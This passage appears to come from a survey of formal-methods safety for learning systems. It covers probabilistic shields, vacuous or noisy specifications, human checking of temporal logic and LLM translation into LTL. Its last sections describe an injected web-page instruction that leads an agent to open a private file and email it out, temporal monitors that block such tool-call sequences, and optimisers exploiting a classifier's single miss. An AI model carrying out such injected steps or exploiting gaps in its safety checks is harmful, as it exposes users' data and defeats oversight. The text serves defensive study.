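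The shields of Heck and colleagues assume exact transition probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use samples to estimate an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability. Their shield keeps the risk within the limit for every MDP whose probabilities fall within those ranges. If the ranges contain the true probabilities with 95% confidence, the limit holds with the same confidence during and after training. The user has to supply either the list of possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities, because a transition that never appears in the samples may still be possible.

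Their shield also avoids the coin-toss problem by requiring more information from the learner. The run starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, the learner declares a budget for each possible next state, and the worst-case average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget. Before the coin toss, it can declare a budget of 1 for the left room and 0 for the right, or the reverse, but not 1 for both. Each acceptable policy therefore remains possible. This is compatible with the result of Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice.

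Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid with bombs, and Pac-Man, using 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often broke the safety limit when samples were few. The robust shields stayed within it, and their rewards approached those of a shield with full knowledge as the samples increased. With too little data, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, and 15 episodes without a violation show only that the violation rate is below 18%, so the case for safety depends on the proof. The samples came from a simulator and included every dangerous action, and on a real robot someone would have to collect them before the shield exists.

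The safety proof also holds for systems with infinitely many states if a finite model captures everything relevant to safety, just as the car's shield tracked only nearby walls. Proving that the shield blocks no more than necessary then also requires assuming that each history in the finite model corresponds to only one history of the real system.

Other shields learn their models without such a proof. Hasanbeig (2020), in *Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, argues that most physical systems cannot be allowed to enter unsafe states, because they may break before any meaningful exploration happens. In cautious reinforcement learning, which the thesis covers, the learner avoids a margin of states around those that its learned model marks as unsafe. Bethell and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to tell safe actions from unsafe ones in environments without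 a model. Heck and colleagues note that methods of this kind could be provably safe if they came with formal guarantees on the accuracy of the model. Without those guarantees, such a shield may reduce the number of violations but cannot ensure that it stays below a particular limit.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) bases adaptive shields on parameterized safety proofs. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its shield on a learned MDP. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers learners that use only recorded data and do not explore.

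### What a shield costs

A shield can keep the learner from finding better policies. If the most valuable delivery is on the ledge, the robot in the hall will never make that delivery. With an exact list of possible transitions, this loss comes from the specification itself, because the safe-set shield allows every policy that is certain to satisfy it. With a coarser list, the loss may be unnecessary. Suppose someone has dried the ramp and the ledge, but the model still lists the slides. The robot could now visit the ledge and return, but the shield stops it from finding this out, so the correction has to come from other data. A shield can also disturb learning even when it permits the best policy. In one of the grid experiments of Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner found the best path only if it could propose three actions in order of preference and received no punishment for unsafe proposals.

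The start state may also fall outside the safe set. In a finite MDP, every policy then has some chance of violating the specification, so a different learning algorithm would not help. The designer can accept some risk up to a limit or require safety only for a fixed period. The algorithm already finds the safe states for fixed periods, since the states left after k rounds are those from which the robot can be sure of staying safe for k more steps. In the example, the ramp remains after one round, so a robot there can stay safe for one more step. Jansen and colleagues instead let the shield fall back on the least dangerous action, which keeps the robot moving but no longer guarantees safety.

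Large state spaces are the main practical obstacle. Two robots on a 10 × 10 grid have 9,900 possible arrangements, and a third robot raises this to 970,200. For general LTL formulas, the time to compute the permitted strategies can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Wen and colleagues show that for simple safety formulas, this time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions.

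The shield can often ignore most of the task. In Pac-Man, the reward depends on which pellets are left, but a collision with a ghost does not. With 40 pellets, leaving them out makes the model about a trillion times smaller. Jansen and colleagues report reductions of at least ten orders of magnitude. If the reduced model is still too large, a program can compute the shield while the robot moves, looking only a few steps ahead from the current state. The shield then guarantees safety only for those steps, so it can fail in the same way as predictive control with a short horizon.

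## Whether the formula says what was meant

A shield for G ¬pit keeps the robot out of the pit but does not protect against dangers the formula leaves out. The guarantees for derived rewards, computed policies and shields all concern the formula as written and the labels that the labelling function assigns. A robot following a policy that satisfies its specification with probability 1 can therefore still hurt someone.

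### Requirements that are missing or never apply

A reward derived from a formula omits any requirement that the formula omits. Suppose a delivery robot has the specification F goal ∧ G ¬pit, and a visitor is standing in the corridor. The robot can wait three steps for the visitor to move, or drive on and knock the visitor over. Both runs satisfy the formula, and a shield for G ¬pit permits both. With a discounted reward for reaching the goal, the run with the collision earns a higher return, because waiting three steps at γ = 0.95 lowers the return by about 14%.

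The designer might then add "whenever a person is near, slow down", which is G (near → slow) in LTL. The part in brackets is true at every step where "near" is false. If dust covers the sensor and it never detects anyone, every run satisfies the formula, however fast the robot moves. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A learner can also find policies that exploit it. If the robot earns extra reward for speed and its sensor cannot detect people behind shelves, the best policy may be to drive fast past the shelves.

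Examining the formula alone does not reveal this fault. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) discarded trivial formulas and those that no run satisfies when they built the test set for *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*. G (near → slow) would pass both filters, because some possible runs satisfy it and others violate it. A tester can find the fault by counting how often "near" is true in recorded runs. If the count is zero after the robot has spent a week in a busy corridor, the sensor is probably broken.

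### Labels that are wrong

Most sensors work but make occasional mistakes. Suppose a sensor misses one hazard in a thousand, and the robot has 5,000 encounters with hazards. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

At least one miss is therefore almost certain, and the expected number is five. Not every miss causes an accident, but with each one the shield may permit an action it should have blocked. To keep the chance of any miss in 5,000 encounters below 1%, the sensor could miss only about one hazard in 500,000. Demonstrating that rate by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about 1.5 million encounters without a miss.

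Real errors often share a cause. If the sensor misses one person in a thousand because it never detects wheelchair users, its error rate will be far higher in a hospital. Tests can also miss these errors. If the tester's program counts violations using the robot's own labels, it will not count violations involving people the sensor missed.

A single false label can have a lasting effect because the automaton's state records it. Suppose the robot on the slow route has a 0.001 chance at each step of wrongly detecting the goal while it waits. In about 2% of runs, this happens before the robot arrives. The automaton then moves to "goal reached" and stays there, so the robot can stand still and collect the full reward.

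According to *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022), the vast majority of work that specifies deep reinforcement learning tasks with LTL or reward machines assumes a perfect labelling function. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this assumption unrealistic because robot sensors are rarely perfect, and introduces a way to learn reward machines from uncertain labels. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) also models a noisy labelling function, and defines rewards over beliefs about the reward machine's state. With such a method, one uncertain detection of the goal need not be treated as proof of arrival. But the probabilities have to be accurate, and a sensor that assigns high probability to wrong labels for wheelchair users would still mislead the learner.

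### Requirements that conflict

Some requirements are reasonable individually but impossible to meet together. For a robot that moves between coloured regions, Bayat and colleagues discarded the formula F (blue ∧ green) because the two regions do not overlap. The formula is satisfiable in general, but no run in this environment satisfies it. Someone who asks a robot to "go to blue and green" probably means F blue ∧ F green, which allows the visits to happen at different times.

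Every policy satisfies the impossible version with probability 0, so this probability can't be used to choose between them. If a model is available, a program can detect the problem before the robot moves by computing the highest satisfaction probability any policy can achieve.

Conflicts that arise only in rare situations are harder to notice. Suppose a formula requires that a car never cross a solid line and never hit a cyclist. A cyclist falls in front of the car, and the only free space is across the line. The automaton moves to "violated" whether the car crosses the line or hits the cyclist, so a reward based only on satisfaction is the same for both outcomes.

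One remedy is a "rulebook", a set of rules with an order of priority, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes for self-driving cars. If the rule about the cyclist ranks above the rule about the line, the car should cross the line. The paper also proposes a smaller core specification for a backup system to maintain when the car leaves the conditions it was designed for. A rulebook resolves only the conflicts that its order covers, so someone still has to decide which rule comes first.

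### Whether people can check a formula

Many researchers call formulas interpretable because they are much shorter than neural networks. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) identified 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications. None of the 25 had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

They then ran an experiment with 62 adults, some of whom knew formal methods. Participants saw a grid on which a blue team had to capture a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player. They also saw an STL specification for the blue team's plans and chose one of three answers:

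- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan that satisfies it loses.

Each participant judged 30 cases. The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees, and contained 17 to 49 symbols. Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%.

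Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually approved ones that allowed the blue team to lose. Approving a specification with a missing requirement is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were about as confident when wrong as when right. Participants preferred the English text, but it did not make them significantly more accurate.

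In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether practice with examples helps. Their 55 adult participants played a simpler game with only two possible answers. Some had to draw three winning runs before answering "valid", or one losing run before answering "invalid". Some of this group also got feedback from the program on whether each run satisfied the specification. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. It was 62% without the drawing task, 66% with it and 67% with feedback as well. Drawing roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant.

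Drawing runs may even have misled some participants. When a specification was invalid, those who wrongly accepted it had more often drawn runs that satisfied it, but three winning runs do not show that every run the specification allows will win. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could instead display runs that barely satisfy the formula, since these might expose cases its author had overlooked, but did not test this.

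These experiments used unfamiliar games, short training and many beginners, so they do not measure how well an experienced engineer checks a familiar system. Siu and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers who knew LTL answered an easier question, whether one given run satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people without training in logic could use an interface to ask for a behaviour as an LTL query and understand the results. But finding examples of a behaviour is easier than showing that a formula permits no harmful run.

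### Translation from ordinary language

Many people who give robots instructions cannot write temporal logic, so researchers use language models to translate for them. One example is the instruction that, every time a robot is at street 5, it must keep away from parking lot 2 until it gets to house 4. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, translate this as

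G (street_5 → (¬parking_lot_2 U house_4)).

Because "until" requires its second part to happen, a robot that passes street 5 and never reaches house 4 violates this formula even if it stays out of the parking lot forever. The English sentence does not show whether the speaker intended this.

Published accuracy figures for translation depend heavily on the test. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* that existing systems translate sentences reliably when placeholders such as "prop_1" replace the real places and actions. The systems had trouble connecting those placeholders to a particular environment, for instance matching "the glass for alcoholic beverage" to the object labelled "wine_glass".

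Bayat and colleagues tested more complicated formulas. They generated 1,475 LTL formulas, described each in four ways and counted a translation as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the original. They also tested the models on 42 requirements from English and colleagues. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the success rates were:

| Model | Generated formulas | Requirements from English and colleagues |
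|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47% | 69% |

Accuracy fell as formulas became larger and more deeply nested. Some of the generated formulas are probably stranger than anything a customer would request, so 69% may understate performance on everyday requests. The English sentences, which language models had paraphrased, also contained errors. The researchers inspected the sentences that no model translated correctly and rewrote 29% of the paraphrases.

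When the propositions referred to the coloured regions of a robot's environment, Claude Opus 4.7 translated correctly only 48% of the time. Bayat and colleagues then used a model to compute controllers for the correct translations that their software supported. They obtained a controller for 97% of these requirements, and every controller satisfied its formula. In this test, translation was therefore much less reliable than computing the controllers.

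A formula with valid syntax can still have the wrong meaning. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), all 26 of GPT-5's specifications in TLA+, a language based on temporal logic, had valid syntax, but only 7 passed a model checker. Schön and colleagues guarantee valid syntax by using a classifier small enough to run on a robot's own computer. It answers a fixed set of questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid, and the formula is assembled from the answers. On one benchmark, this method made 3.6 times fewer errors than the most accurate fine-tuned language model. However, the formula cannot include a requirement that none of the questions cover.

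Translating a requirement into STL also means choosing numbers. *ReasonSTL* (2026) notes that most translation research does not deal with real-valued signals, physical units or thresholds. "Keep a safe distance from the car in front" cannot be translated into STL until someone decides how many metres are safe.

A translator can also return no formula. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates each formula back into English, compares the result with the original instruction, and checks whether repeated translations agree. It accepts a formula only if the resulting score passes a threshold, which it sets using examples with known answers. This limits the share of all instructions for which it accepts a wrong formula, if new instructions resemble the examples.

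Suppose half of all translations are wrong, and the program may accept wrong translations amounting to at most 5% of the total. With a score that perfectly separates right from wrong, it could accept 55% of the translations, and one in eleven of those would be wrong. With a useless score, it could accept only 10%, and half of those would be wrong. Both cases meet the limit, so a user also needs the acceptance rate to know how far to trust an accepted formula.

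Bayat and colleagues instead show the user an English version of the formula and ask for confirmation. This may catch a swapped place name. But in Siu and colleagues' experiment, English text did not make participants significantly more accurate, so a user's confirmation is weak evidence that a complicated formula is right. Bayat and colleagues leave measuring this step's effect on the final controller to future work.

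### Harm and deception

The properties discussed so far are ones that sensors can at least try to measure. Dalrymple and colleagues want to go further and give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach combines a model of the system's environment, a formal safety specification, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification in that model. They argue that tests can miss serious failures, while an explicit specification and model let people inspect the designers' assumptions.

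The main objection is that harm and deception have no agreed labelling function. Dalrymple and colleagues concede much of this. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A rule against advice that the system "believes" is harmful would require a reliable way to determine its beliefs. They also warn that a measurable substitute for harm may work in ordinary situations but fail once a system optimises against it.

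One proposal is to write the formula in logic and use a neural network to classify whether a proposition such as "harmful" is true. The formula is precise, but its guarantee depends on the network's accuracy. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful plans and the network misses one. If a system picks a harmful plan at random, the network catches it 99.9% of the time. If the system instead searches for the highest-reward plan that the network permits, and the missed plan is that plan, the system picks it every time.

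Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do, so the difficulty is not specific to theirs. They suggest that AI systems could criticise specifications and find cases where two candidate formulas give different results. They also point to narrower properties that are easier to define, such as that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials.

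The experiments on human checking weaken the claim that an explicit specification is easy to inspect. It still has an advantage, because a program can search the runs a formula permits for bad ones, and engineers can then correct the formula. The objection is strongest for general-purpose systems, where the disputed word is the whole requirement. For the synthesiser, people can at least write down and debate a list of forbidden sequences.

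### Rules for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, known as tool calls, such as reading a file or sending an email. Tool calls are convenient for temporal logic because software records them exactly, so there is no need to infer from camera images whether the agent called the login tool.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) introduces Agent-C, which checks each proposed tool call against the specification and the calls made so far. In one example, the specification requires the agent to call an authentication tool first. If the agent requests another tool before that, Agent-C detects the violation before the call runs. Agent-C resembles a shield and requires no reinforcement learning. Blocking calls can enforce "never read the record before authentication", but it cannot make an agent eventually finish its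 task.

*AgentLTL* (2026) uses one specification language to measure whether agents follow procedures, to enforce those procedures and to train agents. Its formulas can refer to particular objects, so a rule can require the agent to authenticate the same customer whose record it opens. A program scores the recorded tool calls, without a second language model as judge. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) also checks recorded tool calls against LTL formulas, which can cover the order of actions, the completion of a task and security conditions that must continue to hold.

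Rules about order matter because each step of an attack can look harmless. For example, an instruction hidden in a web page might lead an agent to open a private file and then send an email. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) notes that existing defences mostly apply rules to individual calls or prompts. It tests temporal monitors on recorded attacks from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, to measure how well they detect harmful sequences and how much precision they lose to false alarms. It also examines whether such benchmarks record enough information to evaluate rules about order.

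For a rule such as "after opening a private file, never email an outside address without the user's approval", the record has to show which files are private, which addresses are outside and whether the user approved. If it shows only tool names, the monitor has to either block every email sent after any file is opened or let the attack through. Even a complete record does not show whether an email's text is deceptive. Recorded attacks also cannot show what an agent would do after a monitor blocked one of its calls, because nothing stopped the agent in the recording.
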